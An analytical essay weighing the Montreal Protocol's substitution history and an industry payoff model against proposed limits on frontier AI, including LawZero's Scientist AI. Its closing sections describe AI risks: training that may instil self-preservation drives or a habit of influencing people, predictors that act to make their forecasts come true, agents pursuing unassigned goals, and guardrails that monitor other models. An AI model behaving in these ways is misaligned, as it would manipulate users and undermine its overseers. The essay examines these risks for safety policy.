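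The choice of molecules probably exaggerates the increase. Twelve of the 14 come from a list that the industry's own testing program was studying in December 1988. The study omits compounds that companies had investigated earlier and dropped, such as HCFC-133a, along with any early patents on them. It also omits replacements that were not fluorocarbons. In January 1988, AT&T announced a circuit-board cleaner made from orchard and forest products, which it expected to replace half of its CFC-113 within a year.

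Dugoua argues that the treaty succeeded because it worked in steps. Industry thought it could probably meet the first target, a cut of half. Because the target was binding, companies invested in alternatives, which made further cuts cheaper, and governments could then agree on a full phase-out in 1990. Falkner's account is similar but attributes more power to industry. Governments never seriously considered searching for substitutes themselves, so they depended on producers to tell them what was feasible. The 1987 treaty left HCFCs unrestricted, and they became a major part of what producers sold next.

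### What could the world have done in 1975?

Much of the reduction in CFCs did not depend on HFC-134a. In *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment* (2021), Willi, Ravishankara and colleagues modeled what would have happened if every country had begun replacing CFCs in 1975 with technology the researchers judged available or feasible then. One of them was Mack McFarland, whose calculations had helped persuade DuPont to change its position in 1986.

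The scenario removes 97 percent of CFCs from sprays, replaces nearly all of the CFC-11 in open-cell foam, and cuts leaks through better servicing. HCFC-22 takes over a fifth of CFC-12's refrigerant use from 1980. The scenario leaves out HFC-134a, which DuPont and others had developed and tested in the 1970s, because nobody produced it commercially until after the treaty.

In the model, ozone-destroying chlorine and bromine over the middle latitudes peak about 20 percent lower than they really did and return to their 1980 level about 20 years sooner. The Antarctic ozone hole still forms, but it is smaller and shallower.

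Some of the scenario's assumptions are generous. It ends all use of CFC-113 in 1975, although the water-based cleaners that replaced it in electronics arrived around 1988. It also relies on servicing equipment that American companies announced in 1989, and it includes no cost estimates. But the biggest single change, in sprays, needed nothing new, as the American ban had shown by 1978. Even in this optimistic scenario, though, four-fifths of the demand for CFC-12 as a refrigerant has no chemical replacement.

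### How far had HFC-134a come?

| Stage | 1976 | 1980 | September 1986 | March 1988 | 1990–91 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecule | Identified | Identified | Identified | Identified | Identified |
| Process | Under study | Patented | Patented | Patented, with improvements under way | In commercial use |
| Toxicity tests | Incomplete | Incomplete | Incomplete | Short-term tests done | Long-term tests under way |
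| Equipment | None | None | None | In development | Demonstrated, with tests continuing |
| Full-size plant | None | None | None | None; DuPont announced one in September | Starting up |
| Acceptable price | No | No | Only with limits on CFCs | Only with limits on CFCs | First sales, as CFC limits tighten |

DuPont changed its position in 1986 with the first two stages complete. It knew enough to estimate the time and the price, and to expect to be among the first to finish, but bad toxicity results could still have ended the project. When it promised to give up CFCs in March 1988, toxicity testing and work on equipment were further along but unfinished. The company worded its promise to protect itself. According to GAO, DuPont told EPA that it would stop production as soon as substitutes became available, and the year 2000 was only a target.

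## Does industry accept restraint only when it has a profitable substitute?

Companies obeyed limits on ozone-depleting chemicals whether or not they had something profitable to sell instead, but those that campaigned for a limit generally expected to earn more with it than by opposing it. A profitable substitute was one reason to expect this. Fear of a worse rule and money already spent on complying could be others.

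### What does "accept" mean?

A company can accept a limit by obeying it, by ceasing to fight it, or by lobbying for it.

Obeying takes only enforcement. The American CFC producers obeyed the 1978 spray ban although they had no replacement propellant to sell.

A company stops fighting a restriction when further opposition would hurt it more than it is likely to help. The French producer Atochem opposed the Montreal Protocol until the negotiations ended and grudgingly declared its support soon afterward. Falkner points out that CFC producers could still have tried to sabotage the treaty while governments were writing it into national law, as companies often do, but they did not.

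Lobbying for a limit is the most demanding way for a company to accept restraint, because the company has to use its own influence to bring about a rule that restricts it. DuPont began doing this in September 1986.

If "accept" means "obey", the 1978 ban shows that the claim is false. It is much more plausible as a claim about lobbying.

### When does it pay to support a limit?

Suppose a company must either support a proposed limit or oppose it. If the company supports the limit, the government adopts it. If the company opposes the limit, there is a probability *p* that it ends up with something worse, such as a stricter rule or one that does not bind its foreign competitors. Otherwise there is no rule at all. Supporting the limit pays when

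profit under the limit > (1 − *p*) × profit with no rule + *p* × profit under the worse rule

The right-hand side is the profit the company can expect, on average, from opposing the limit.

This example uses invented figures, not estimates of DuPont's business. A producer earns $25 million a year from CFCs. A rule that applied only in the United States would reduce that to $5 million. A worldwide limit would end its CFC sales but create a market for its substitute, which would earn $0.50 a pound before subtracting the new plants' cost of $60 million a year.

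If the producer sells 200 million pounds of the substitute, it earns $100 million minus $60 million, or $40 million, which is more than the $25 million from CFCs. The producer should therefore support the limit even if it faces no threat.

At 150 million pounds, the substitute earns only $15 million, and the producer would rather keep selling CFCs. But opposing the limit risks a worse rule that would cost the producer $20 million. If the probability of that rule is *p*, opposing the limit is worth $25 million minus $20 million × *p*, which is less than the $15 million from the substitute when *p* is above one half.

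| Substitute sold per year | Profit under the limit | When supporting the limit pays |
|---|---|---|
| 200 million pounds | $40 million | Always |
| 170 million pounds | $25 million | If there is any risk of the worse rule |
| 150 million pounds | $15 million | If the risk is above 50% |
| 140 million pounds | $10 million | If the risk is above 75% |
| 130 million pounds or less | $5 million or less | Never |

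A credible threat can therefore take the place of a better product, within limits. Below 130 million pounds, this threat is not enough, because the producer would earn at least as much under the US-only rule. A threat to eliminate the producer's profit would lower the minimum to 120 million pounds.

We can use the same figures to work out when a company should stop fighting the limit. At 150 million pounds, the limit costs the producer $10 million a year compared with no rule, so a lobbying campaign that makes the limit 10 percentage points less likely is worth $1 million a year. If the campaign costs more than that, the producer should drop it, even though it still dislikes the limit.

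The model leaves out a lot, including that one company's support rarely decides what a government does, and that managers have to guess both the risk of a worse rule and the sales of a product they have not yet made. But it fits DuPont's change of position between 1980, when the only limit proposed was a US rule, and 1986, when a worldwide one had become possible.

### How trade measures protected companies that complied

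A company that gives up CFCs can still lose customers to one that does not. The Montreal Protocol dealt with this by restricting trade with countries that stayed outside it. Members had to stop importing the controlled CFCs from those countries after about a year, and products containing CFCs after about four years. The treaty also raised the possibility of banning products made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFC-113.

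A ban on importing only the gas would have let manufacturers build refrigerators with cheap CFC-12 in countries outside the treaty and ship them to customers in member countries. In the invented example, if such imports took 50 million pounds of a 200-million-pound market, the producer's profit would fall from $40 million to $15 million. The producer would then support the limit only under a serious threat.

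Dugoua argues that the trade measures made the treaty economically binding and gave competing firms a level playing field. They also gave governments a reason to join. According to Andersen and colleagues, many of the developing-country factories that used ozone-depleting chemicals belonged to multinationals based in member countries or made goods for export to them. In Thailand, multinationals' exports accounted for 80 to 90 percent of the use of these chemicals as solvents. A government that stayed outside the treaty would have put such exports at risk, though a country that met the treaty's requirements without joining could still trade normally.

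The Protocol could take effect once eleven countries representing two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it, so no single producing country could block it. The rule the United States had asked for shortly before the conference would have let one country do so. Banerjee (2025), in *Montreal Protocol*, counts 198 ratifications. The trade measures were only one reason so many countries joined. Developing countries also got ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, the promise of a fund to cover the agreed extra costs of switching. The fund has since spent more than $3 billion.

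### Seven ozone cases

The table compares what companies did with what they could earn from the replacement. "Producers" are the companies that made the old chemical.

| Case | Replacement and who gained from it | What companies did |
|---|---|---|
| American CFC producers, 1978 | Hydrocarbons and pumps; nothing for the producers | Opposed the spray ban, then obeyed it |
| European spray makers, after 1987 | Hydrocarbons, which were cheaper for spray makers; nothing for the producers | Switched well before the treaty required it |
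| Electronics firms, after 1987 | New cleaning methods, or no cleaning; nothing for the producers | Called CFC-113 essential, then gave it up early |
| Hoechst, a German CFC producer, from 1988 | HFCs, which Hoechst hoped to sell | Supported a phase-out, then stopped production early |
| German refrigerator makers, 1992–96 | Hydrocarbon refrigerants; nothing for the producers | Opposed the new refrigerators, then made them |
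| Methyl bromide growers, from the 1990s | Other ways to treat soil; nothing for the producers | Won large exemptions |
| HFC limits in the United States, to 2026 | New refrigerants and equipment; profits for those who make them | Many makers defended the limits, while other companies sought delays |

In several of these cases, the chemical's users could replace it without the producer's help, so the producer's profits mattered much less.

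### When users left the producers behind

After the Montreal Protocol, European CFC producers offered spray makers HCFC-22, which needed few changes to the filling process. Johnson Wax (also known as SC Johnson) and Talbec chose propellants that did not harm ozone and advertised their products as "ozone friendly". Other brands then found it hard to defend HCFCs, and within two years the industry was switching to hydrocarbons. By the end of the 1980s, most European countries were on course to meet the European Community's target of cutting CFCs in sprays by 90 percent by the end of 1990, although the treaty required only a freeze by then.

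Converting to hydrocarbons cost more at first, but they were cheaper than HCFCs. They had been cheap in the 1970s too, yet most European spray makers kept using CFCs for more than a decade. So a profitable substitute was not enough to bring about restraint, and companies adopted the one they already had only when the treaty and competitors' advertising pushed them to.

Electronics firms had a harder technical problem. Chemical companies warned that CFC-113, the solvent these firms used, would be harder to replace than CFC-11 or CFC-12. The US military, the world's largest buyer of electronics, required its suppliers to use CFC solvents. At first, the firms hoped the chemical industry would find a replacement or governments would give them plenty of time.

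Firms that used the solvent CFC-113 changed course when companies such as AT&T and Nortel found ways to do without it. Falkner reports that world use fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992, a drop of 54 percent. The solvent accounted for only a small part of a finished product's value, and the firms did not depend on chemical companies for their success. They were also used to changing their manufacturing methods quickly.

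The approaching rules also mattered. An environmental manager at a large electronics firm told Maxwell and Briscoe, "The writing was on the wall. It was going to happen sooner or later." The firm preferred to move at its own pace. Public embarrassment may have helped, since in 1987 NRDC had named AT&T and IBM among the country's largest CFC emitters. The military later dropped its specifications.

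Refrigeration manufacturers, by contrast, worked closely with the chemical companies and waited for them to supply a replacement. The manufacturers' use of ozone-depleting chemicals rose from about 420,000 tonnes in 1985 to more than 480,000 in 1990. They waited partly because refrigerants were harder to replace than propellants, and not only out of loyalty to suppliers. But the prospect of a chemical substitute that would earn producers money also seems to have encouraged them to wait.

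American carmakers waited so long to switch that producers were ready to stop making CFCs before the carmakers could do without them. DuPont planned to stop in 1994, the year carmakers planned to begin introducing air conditioners that ran on HFC-134a. About 140 million cars already on the road would still need CFCs for servicing. After the carmakers lobbied, the US government asked DuPont to keep making CFCs for another year.

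### Hoechst and the German refrigerator

Hoechst, Germany's largest CFC producer, seems at first to fit the claim because it planned to sell HFCs as replacements. In December 1988, after a parliamentary commission called for a 95 percent cut, Hoechst endorsed an eventual phase-out. The following April it set itself a deadline of 1995, and in 1994 it became the first chemical company to stop making CFCs.

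But Hoechst was giving up little. CFCs brought in about 200 million marks a year, roughly 0.5 percent of its turnover, and the company was already moving from bulk chemicals to more profitable specialties. By Falkner's account, its managers did not think such a small business was worth more bad publicity. Greenpeace was campaigning against Hoechst, though the protests peaked in the summer of 1989, after the company had set its deadline. The hope of selling HFCs, the threat of German rules and the low cost of leaving all gave Hoechst reason to stop making CFCs, so we cannot tell from this case which mattered most.

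Hoechst and Solvay, Germany's only other CFC producer, also asked their government to seek the same deadlines across Europe. Like DuPont in 1986, they wanted competitors to face the same limits.

Part of Hoechst's expected market then disappeared. Greenpeace wanted refrigerators that used hydrocarbons, a technology manufacturers had already rejected. In June 1992 it arranged for DKK Scharfenstein, a nearly bankrupt East German company, to build ten of them. The large German manufacturers campaigned against the idea, but customers liked it, and the manufacturers damaged their own reputations. By 1996, hydrocarbon systems had 90 percent of the German household market.

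The hydrocarbon refrigerator made little progress in the United States, where safety rules effectively kept it out and manufacturers had already chosen HFC-134a. Large commercial systems also kept using HCFCs and HFCs. Chemical producers therefore kept most of the refrigerant market, even though they lost household refrigerators in Germany.

The producers' disagreements about HCFCs are better evidence that they lobbied according to what they had to sell. DuPont and Atochem, which were expanding production of both HCFCs and HFCs, resisted early limits on HCFCs. ICI had moved more decisively into HFCs and told the British government that an early switch was feasible. European governments had resisted strict CFC limits in the mid-1980s, but by the early 1990s they were mostly pressing for a faster end to some HCFCs, while the United States defended them.

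### Methyl bromide

Farmers used methyl bromide, a pesticide gas that destroys ozone, to treat soil before planting crops such as strawberries and tomatoes. In 1997, members of the Montreal Protocol agreed to end most uses in industrialized countries by 2005, but they allowed exemptions for "critical" uses.

The companies that made methyl bromide had no replacement to sell, and they fought to have the treaty's expert committee report that no alternatives existed. But in 1998 the committee said alternatives were available for 95 percent of uses. American growers replied that switching would cost them sales to competitors in Europe and China, and economists disagreed about how large the losses would be.

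The exemption rules helped the growers. To keep using a CFC, a country had to show that the use was necessary for health, safety or the functioning of society, but for methyl bromide a government only had to find that going without it would significantly disrupt a market. The US government backed its growers and warned other treaty members in 2003 that refusing the exemptions could destroy American support for the treaty.

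Members gave way and approved almost 10,000 tonnes for American strawberries and tomatoes in 2005, the year the phase-out was supposed to take effect. The United States had used about 25,000 tonnes in 1991, roughly half of it on California strawberries and Florida tomatoes. Growers of the two crops could therefore still use about four-fifths as much as they had 14 years earlier.

In the model's terms, neither the producers nor the growers could earn more under the limit, and they had little reason to fear a stricter one because the government that would have had to impose it was on their side.

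Even so, American exemptions had fallen to a little over 5,000 tonnes by 2007, and the European Union's were only about 700. Most users in industrialized countries had to give up methyl bromide even though its producers gained nothing. The lack of a profitable substitute made it easier to delay the limit in the United States, where users were influential, but did not prevent it.

### What did DuPont gain?

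DuPont's plan to sell less at higher prices relied partly on each large producer specializing in certain compounds, which would limit competition. HCFCs were to meet up to 40 percent of the former demand for CFCs.

Like electronics, refrigeration and air conditioning turned out to be a smaller market than DuPont had hoped. Manufacturers used refrigerant more efficiently, and repair shops began to recover and reuse it instead of releasing it. According to Andersen and colleagues, companies sold more than $2 billion worth of recovery equipment within a year of its development.

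When a limit makes a product scarce, its price rises, and companies still allowed to make it can earn more with no extra effort. Congress taxed CFCs to capture part of this windfall.

Limits on HCFCs did more damage to DuPont's plans. The company told Congress in January 1990 that refrigeration and air conditioning needed HCFCs, and argued that even the possibility of regulation would discourage investment. Congress limited them anyway that year and scheduled an eventual ban on HCFC-22, then the most widely used substitute. By 1991, Maxwell and Briscoe report, DuPont accepted regulation of the most damaging HCFCs but still defended the less damaging ones. The producers won time abroad. In 1995 the treaty's members set a phase-out date of 2020 for industrialized countries and allowed another ten years for servicing existing equipment.

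DuPont also resisted a faster end to CFCs, though it had supported a limit in 1986. In January 1990 it testified that a phase-out by July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption", according to the Cry Wolf Project, which collects industry warnings about regulation. By 1991, as its replacements came onto the market and the findings on ozone worsened, DuPont was urging EPA to speed up the timetable.

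Andersen and colleagues estimate that about 85 percent of former CFC uses went to not-in-kind methods, containment or doing without, which gives a rough idea of how much revenue producers stood to lose. If the remaining 15 percent of uses made up 15 percent of the volume, the price would have had to rise almost sevenfold to keep revenue the same. At two to five times the old price, the range DuPont gave in 1987, revenue would have fallen to between 30 and 75 percent of its former level. It would have risen only at prices in the upper part of Maxwell and Briscoe's range of five to ten times the old price.

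This calculation is crude, because the estimate covers many chemicals besides CFCs and a smaller business can still earn more if its margins are wide enough. Growth in air conditioning also enlarged the market that remained.

The two main accounts of the business side differ on whether producers gained from replacing CFCs. Maxwell and Briscoe write that DuPont and the other large producers gained substantially, though they acknowledge that lost markets and new rules reduced those gains. Falkner concludes that the industry never found a "win-win solution", because it gave up a profitable niche and had to pay for the conversion. The disagreement can't be settled from these accounts because neither gives DuPont's profits from the replacements.

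They may also be comparing DuPont's results with different alternatives. In the invented example, a producer that expects to sell 200 million pounds and sells only 150 million earns $15 million. That is $10 million less than it would earn with no rule, and $10 million more than under the US-only rule. Similarly, DuPont could have been right to support a treaty that left it worse off than if nobody had ever regulated CFCs.

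DuPont was large enough to take that risk. CFCs provided about 2 percent of its revenue in 1987. Smaller companies could not easily afford the new plants, and the three smallest American CFC producers had all changed owners by 1989.

### HFC limits and the 2026 rollback

HFCs, which replaced CFCs, eventually needed replacing too because they warm the climate. Members of the Montreal Protocol agreed in 2016 to reduce them, and Congress required American cuts through the American Innovation and Manufacturing (AIM) Act of 2020. Members of both parties supported the act, partly because companies that made alternatives had factories in many states.

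In 2023, EPA set deadlines for using less harmful refrigerants in new equipment. In May 2026, under the Trump administration, it relaxed many of them. The rules limit each refrigerant's global warming potential, which compares its warming effect with that of the same weight of carbon dioxide. EPA's *Phasedown of Hydrofluorocarbons* (2026) raises the limit for new supermarket systems from 150 or 300, depending on the system, to 1,400 until 2032. EPA expects all the changes together to save $976 million by 2050.

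*EPA's HFC delay tests Trump's made in America agenda* (Chemnick, 2026) reports that many manufacturers opposed EPA's delay of its HFC requirements. Solstice Advanced Materials, which makes alternatives to HFCs, asked EPA to preserve the requirements as far as possible and suggested shorter extensions. This is what we would expect if industry accepts restraint only when it has a profitable substitute.

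Other objections came from companies that had spent money preparing for the rules. Hillphoenix, which makes supermarket refrigeration equipment that runs on carbon dioxide, had tripled the workforce at a factory in Georgia. Lennox, which makes air conditioners and refrigeration equipment, had millions of dollars invested in materials for orders that customers might now cancel. John Hurst runs the Alliance for Responsible Atmospheric Policy, the successor to the trade association that DuPont helped organize in 1980. He said the delay amounted to "rewarding the companies that did not invest".

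In June, HARDI, a trade association for heating and cooling distributors, announced that it and two contractors' associations were challenging parts of the rule in court (HARDI 2026). It called the change of deadlines "legally flawed, economically reckless" (Slone 2026, *HVACR Trade Groups Challenge EPA Refrigerant Rule in Federal Court*). In August, industry groups asked the court to hear their case quickly, arguing that the delay hurt manufacturers that had invested in complying (Cheuk 2026, *Industry groups ask DC Circuit to fast-track lawsuit over HFC rollback*).

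This spending changes the result in the invented example, because once the producer has built its plants, it must pay the $60 million a year whether it uses them or not. If the government then withdraws the limit and customers go back to CFCs, the producer earns $25 million from CFCs but still pays $60 million for the idle plants, so it loses $35 million. At 150 million pounds, it would have preferred no rule before it invested. Afterward it should defend the limit even without any threat, because it would then earn $15 million instead of losing $35 million.

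The risk of a rollback also makes companies less willing to invest. At 200 million pounds, the producer earns $40 million if the limit lasts and loses $35 million if the government withdraws it. A 20 percent chance of withdrawal lowers its expected profit to $25 million, the same amount it could earn by staying with CFCs. Companies that lost money in 2026 may be slower to prepare for the next deadline.

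Industry was divided over the limits. Beveridge & Diamond's *EPA Finalizes Targeted Relief from HFC Technology Transitions Rule* reports that several industry groups had petitioned EPA and sued over the 2023 rule to get this relief. Alta Refrigeration, a Georgia manufacturer, sued because it thought the rollback did not go far enough, according to McKenna's *The Trump Administration Praised a Georgia Manufacturer* (2026).

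The 2026 rule changed equipment deadlines but did not repeal the AIM Act, which also requires cuts in HFC production. EPA (2026) says it must carry out the act unless Congress amends it. In June the Supreme Court declined to hear a challenge to EPA's powers, leaving in place a ruling that upheld how the agency had carried out the act (Kurt 2026, *SCOTUS Declines to Hear Refrigerant Case Seeking to Curb EPA Power*). Companies that make alternatives can therefore still expect a market, though later than they had planned.

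### What is left of the claim?

In almost all of these cases, users could replace the chemical at a cost they could bear, or give up a product they did not much need. The cases therefore provide little evidence about whether a government could impose a limit on something its users valued highly and could not replace.

The claim holds in a narrower form. A company will usually lobby for a limit only if it expects to do better under that limit than by opposing it. It may expect this because it has a profitable substitute, fears a worse rule, or has already paid to comply, and it will usually want its competitors to face the same limit. Restraint itself requires that users have an acceptable alternative and that a government be willing to enforce the rule against those who would rather not switch, but it does not require the producer to profit.

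## What would play the part of the substitute for frontier AI?

No available product could replace frontier AI models the way HFC-134a replaced CFC-12. The candidates are narrow tools, a non-agentic system called Scientist AI, existing models, and future models with proven safety properties. Existing models are the only general-purpose candidate that customers can buy now, but they would still pose their current risks. Scientist AI is the most direct attempt to keep a model's intelligence while removing what makes it dangerous. Its developers plan to demonstrate their first working products in 2027.

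### What would a limit restrain?

The main proposals would restrict the training or release of ever more capable general models and leave most other AI alone. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2023) argues for preventing the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. His proposal would ban systems that are highly autonomous, general and capable all at once. Systems with only one of these properties would remain legal, such as AlphaGo, which played Go superbly and did nothing else. Systems with two would need careful management.

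Other proposals set limits based on computing power. Aaron Scher's *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025) describes a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to prevent superintelligence. The treaty would ban the largest training runs and monitor medium-sized ones. Companies could still run small experiments and offer existing models to customers. The treaty would also ban research into better AI methods, because these could let developers keep making progress without more chips.

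A company facing only a release limit could still build a stronger model and use it internally. Under a training limit, it would need another use for its chips and researchers.

### Writers who compare AI with ozone

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), a proposal for national moratoria leading to a treaty, cites the ozone case as a precedent for giving up a dangerous technology. It describes a shift from CFCs to safer HFCs, but most of the old uses of CFCs did not switch to HFCs or any other related compound.

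*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes the Montreal Protocol's success to clear scientific consensus, identifiable alternative technologies, and economic arrangements that made cooperation attractive to poorer countries. When the protocol was signed, the main replacement refrigerant had been identified but was unfinished, and there was not yet a consensus on the ozone hole. The paper adds that AI moves faster, involves more kinds of actors, and affects competition more immediately.

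Center for Humane Technology's *The Crisis That United Humanity* (2025), a podcast episode with Susan Solomon, looks to the ozone treaty for lessons about AI. Its summary describes all 198 members as making the deal in Montreal, but only 24 nations and the European Commission signed in 1987. The actual history is more encouraging for AI because it suggests a limit could start with a few important countries.

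Keeping such a limit may be harder than agreeing on it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that no state has withdrawn from either ozone treaty, although both permit it. Staying in the treaties became easier as alternatives to CFCs improved. With AI, better chips and methods could make a forbidden model cheaper to build every year, which would make leaving an agreement more tempting.

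Others have looked for something that inspectors could count, as they counted kilograms of CFCs. In a forum post, alexbaxter1 proposes a verifiable limit on the computing power used in a training run, because the hardware is physical, expensive and hard to make. Josephine Schwab would make capability thresholds legally binding, but acknowledges that rapid progress makes them hard to set. Computing power is easier to measure than capability, but better methods can get a stronger model out of the same chips, while a kilogram of CFC-12 always contains the same amount of chlorine.

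Some people reject the comparison. When Tom Dlal marked the treaty's 37th anniversary on a forum, one commenter called ozone "an exceptionally easy problem", with few plants, a concentrated industry and easy substitution. That describes spray cans fairly well, but not refrigeration, where the new refrigerants took years to develop and adopt. Another commenter replied that only a handful of labs build frontier models, so governments could pause them for a while fairly easily. Having few labs would make a pause easier to enforce, but customers would still need something to use instead.

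### Few producers, but a much bigger business

AI has an even narrower bottleneck in its hardware. Scher speculatively estimates that about three factories worldwide make the main processing component of advanced AI chips, and argues that inspectors could track everything leaving them. The American spray ban could start with five chemical companies in 1978 for much the same reason.

Much more money is at stake in AI than was at stake in CFCs. Scher puts the CFC market at around $10 billion at the time of the Montreal Protocol and contrasts it with Nvidia's stock market value of $4 trillion. This exaggerates the gap, because the CFC figure is a year's sales, while a company's value reflects many years of expected profits. Scher roughly estimates that the AI industry is 30 times larger than the CFC industry was. Joseph Glas of DuPont spoke of a $3 billion CFC market, which would make the difference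 greater.

CFCs brought in about 2 percent of DuPont's revenue, so the company could stop making them and stay in business. Some AI laboratories sell little besides frontier models and products built on them. One of these, OpenAI, was valued at $852 billion in March 2026, according to *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026). Google has other large businesses, so it could more easily survive a limit on its models, though it too would lose a great deal.

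The most important difference is in the product. Chemists could take the chlorine out of a refrigerant and keep most of what customers wanted.

In AI, the risk may come from the capability that customers pay for. Scher points out that more powerful AI is also more dangerous. The ability to carry out a long project without supervision makes a system valuable, but it would also help the system pursue a goal nobody gave it.

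Bengio, Cohen and colleagues argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) that intelligence can be separated from agency, the ability to act on the world in pursuit of goals. If they are right, developers could remove agency from a model much as chemists removed chlorine from refrigerants. But many customers want agency, whereas refrigerator buyers had no reason to want chlorine.

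### Four questions about each candidate

In the payoff model, a substitute matters because it increases what a company can earn under a limit. The table compares the candidates on whether they could do that and whether the advantage would last.

| Candidate | Does it give customers what they want? | Can companies sell it at a margin? | Would today's leading firms have an advantage? | Could a firm outside the rules undercut it? |
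|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow tools | Yes, for well-defined tasks | Probably, if many customers need the same tool | Limited | Yes, with a general model that needs no custom development |
| Scientist AI | Yes for forecasts and safety checks, but it does not do the work itself | Unknown | In computing power, but not in the design | Yes, with an agent that does the whole job |
| Existing models | Yes, until a better model appears | Yes, but prices could fall | Large at first | Yes, with a stronger model |
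| Models with proven safety | Yes, if the proof does not reduce capability | Only if someone will pay for the proof | Unclear | Yes, unless customers or the law require the proof |

The problem in the last column is less serious than it looks, because the new refrigerants also needed trade measures to protect them from cheap CFCs. But those CFCs provided much the same cooling for less money, while an AI company outside the rules could offer a better product, and customers might pay more for it.

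### Narrow tools

Aguirre's preferred alternative is "Tool AI", which people can control and which does not replace them. The "Engineering the future" chapter of his essay *Keep The Future Human* argues that we would lose surprisingly little by stopping at Tool AI. AI could improve nuclear physics by giving physicists better tools, without becoming a nuclear physicist itself. Engineers could also combine several limited components into a more capable system that people can monitor.

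The chapter admits that cures for diseases would take longer and calls this "a real cost". It argues for waiting anyway, because people could collect the benefits of AGI later if someone found a safe way to build it. This argument is stronger for society than for a company's shareholders, who would also have to wait.

Narrow tools already work in many fields, including speech recognition, image generation and scientific prediction, and some outperform people at their task. Their safety is also easier to check. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws on policing, explains that a bounded task, known data and measurable results make such checks practical. Developers of general-purpose models have no equivalent process.

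That paper recommends a narrow tool wherever one is viable, but predicts that often none will be. The training data may not exist, the task may be too new, or development may cost too much. General models are attractive partly because a customer can start using one without paying anyone to build it.

A simulated market gives some reason to think that specialized AI agents can compete with a generalist. In *Economy of Minds* (2026), agents bid in auctions for the right to work on financial questions. The researchers added a generalist with all four available tools, including search of company filings and the web. They thought it might take over, but the specialists kept winning many auctions. The generalist's instructions had to cover so many kinds of work that they became broad and cautious.

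This is weak evidence that specialized models could replace general ones, though. The agents differed in their tools and written instructions, and the experiment did not compare a general model with a model trained for one task. A company could divide work among specialized agents and still run all of them on a frontier model.

Alternatives are scarce now, but they may not be technically inferior. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) argues that a small number of companies chose the dominant route for commercial reasons, and that adoption did not depend mainly on benchmark scores. Other routes were abandoned under pressure from investors and competitors. A limit could relieve some of that pressure by stopping competitors from racing ahead with larger models.

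Keep The Future Human predicts that Tool AI would still be "an enormous industry", but gives no sales or profit figures. It predicts that companies would spend their money on making smaller models better and more specialized, and that startups would have plenty of room. Chip makers would keep many customers. The leading laboratories would be at greater risk, because knowledge of a hospital or a factory could matter more than the ability to train the largest model. Narrow tools could serve customers well but earn these laboratories little, just as the pumps and hydrocarbons that replaced CFC sprays earned little for CFC producers.

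### Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues proposed Scientist AI in February 2025 as an alternative to AI agents, and that June Bengio founded LawZero, a Montreal non-profit, to develop it. The system's central component, the Predictor, estimates the probability that a given statement is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the Predictor receives the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030 and returns 0.05.

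An ordinary language model first learns to continue human text. Developers then train it to give answers that people approve of. Bengio and colleagues think the first stage can teach it human drives such as self-preservation, and the second can teach it to influence people instead of informing them. Scientist AI would change both the data and the training.

The data would separate facts from people's claims. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), a company states that its product is safe. The data would record only that the company said so, and the Predictor would still have to infer from all the evidence whether the product is safe.

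The training would reward the Predictor for explaining a fixed set of evidence, but never for a prediction's effects on the world. LawZero calls this "consequence-invariance". Without it, a Predictor with a stake in its own forecasts might act to make them come true. LawZero compares this to a footballer who predicts that their own team will lose and then plays badly to make sure it does.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) illustrates what consequence invariance rules out, using a number that moves up or down by one at each step. The published forecast affects the odds of each move. A system with the goal of bringing the number to 10 would push it up from below 10 and down from above. A consequence-invariant Predictor cannot do this because it must treat up and down as mirror images, so it would have to pull just as hard toward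 −10. However, the rule does not prevent the Predictor from pushing the number toward zero, because zero is its own mirror image.

A separate guardrail decides whether to release each answer. It compares the chance of harm if the system answers with the chance if it stays silent:

added risk = logit(chance of harm if released) − logit(chance of harm if withheld)

Here logit(*p*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), the logarithm of the odds, and the system counts a negative result as zero. Suppose a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. In LawZero's example, the Predictor estimates a 30 percent chance that releasing its answer would cause harm. If the chance of harm without the answer were 1 percent (an invented figure), the added risk would be −0.85 − (−4.60) = 3.75. Answering would multiply the odds of harm by about 42, and the system would withhold the answer if its threshold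 were below 3.75.

The 2026 paper also argues that training would rarely produce a dangerous Predictor. To cause serious harm, a Predictor would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions. The overall risk is small if such Predictors are very rare among those that fit the training objective equally well and training doesn't particularly favor them over the others.

That conclusion depends on assumptions that nobody has yet tested in a full system. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) proposes experiments to test them. It describes what the process for sorting facts from claims must achieve, but does not supply a finished one. According to the paper, consequence-invariance is hard to verify from a model's behavior. The argument does not cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or larger agentic systems built around the Predictor.

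LawZero says there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety", because the same honesty that makes predictions useful also makes deception unlikely. This theoretical result is about predictions, and it does not show that Scientist AI would match a frontier model at the work customers want done. LawZero could add separate, auditable code that lets the system use tools and take actions. The safety argument for the Predictor would not then cover the whole product, and LawZero would have more left to prove as Scientist AI came closer to replacing an agent.

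The original proposal gives Scientist AI three uses: helping human scientists, checking the actions of other AI systems, and helping researchers build superintelligence more safely. Checking other systems will probably come first. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November 2026, Scientist AI would monitor models such as Claude and Gemini and block actions too likely to cause harm.

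A guardrail for frontier models would be closer to the equipment that recovered refrigerant from old machines than to a new refrigerant. *AI Safety* also treats it as one part of a wider safety system. A good guardrail would make existing models less harmful and might make customers more willing to buy them. That demand might help producers accept safety rules, but it would not help them accept a limit on stronger models.

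LawZero's funding has grown quickly. It was about $30 million at launch and more than $35 million by August 2025, according to *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research* (Hemmadi, 2025). In September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany. *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026) reports that the money will help pay for a Berlin office and dedicated computing infrastructure in Canada.

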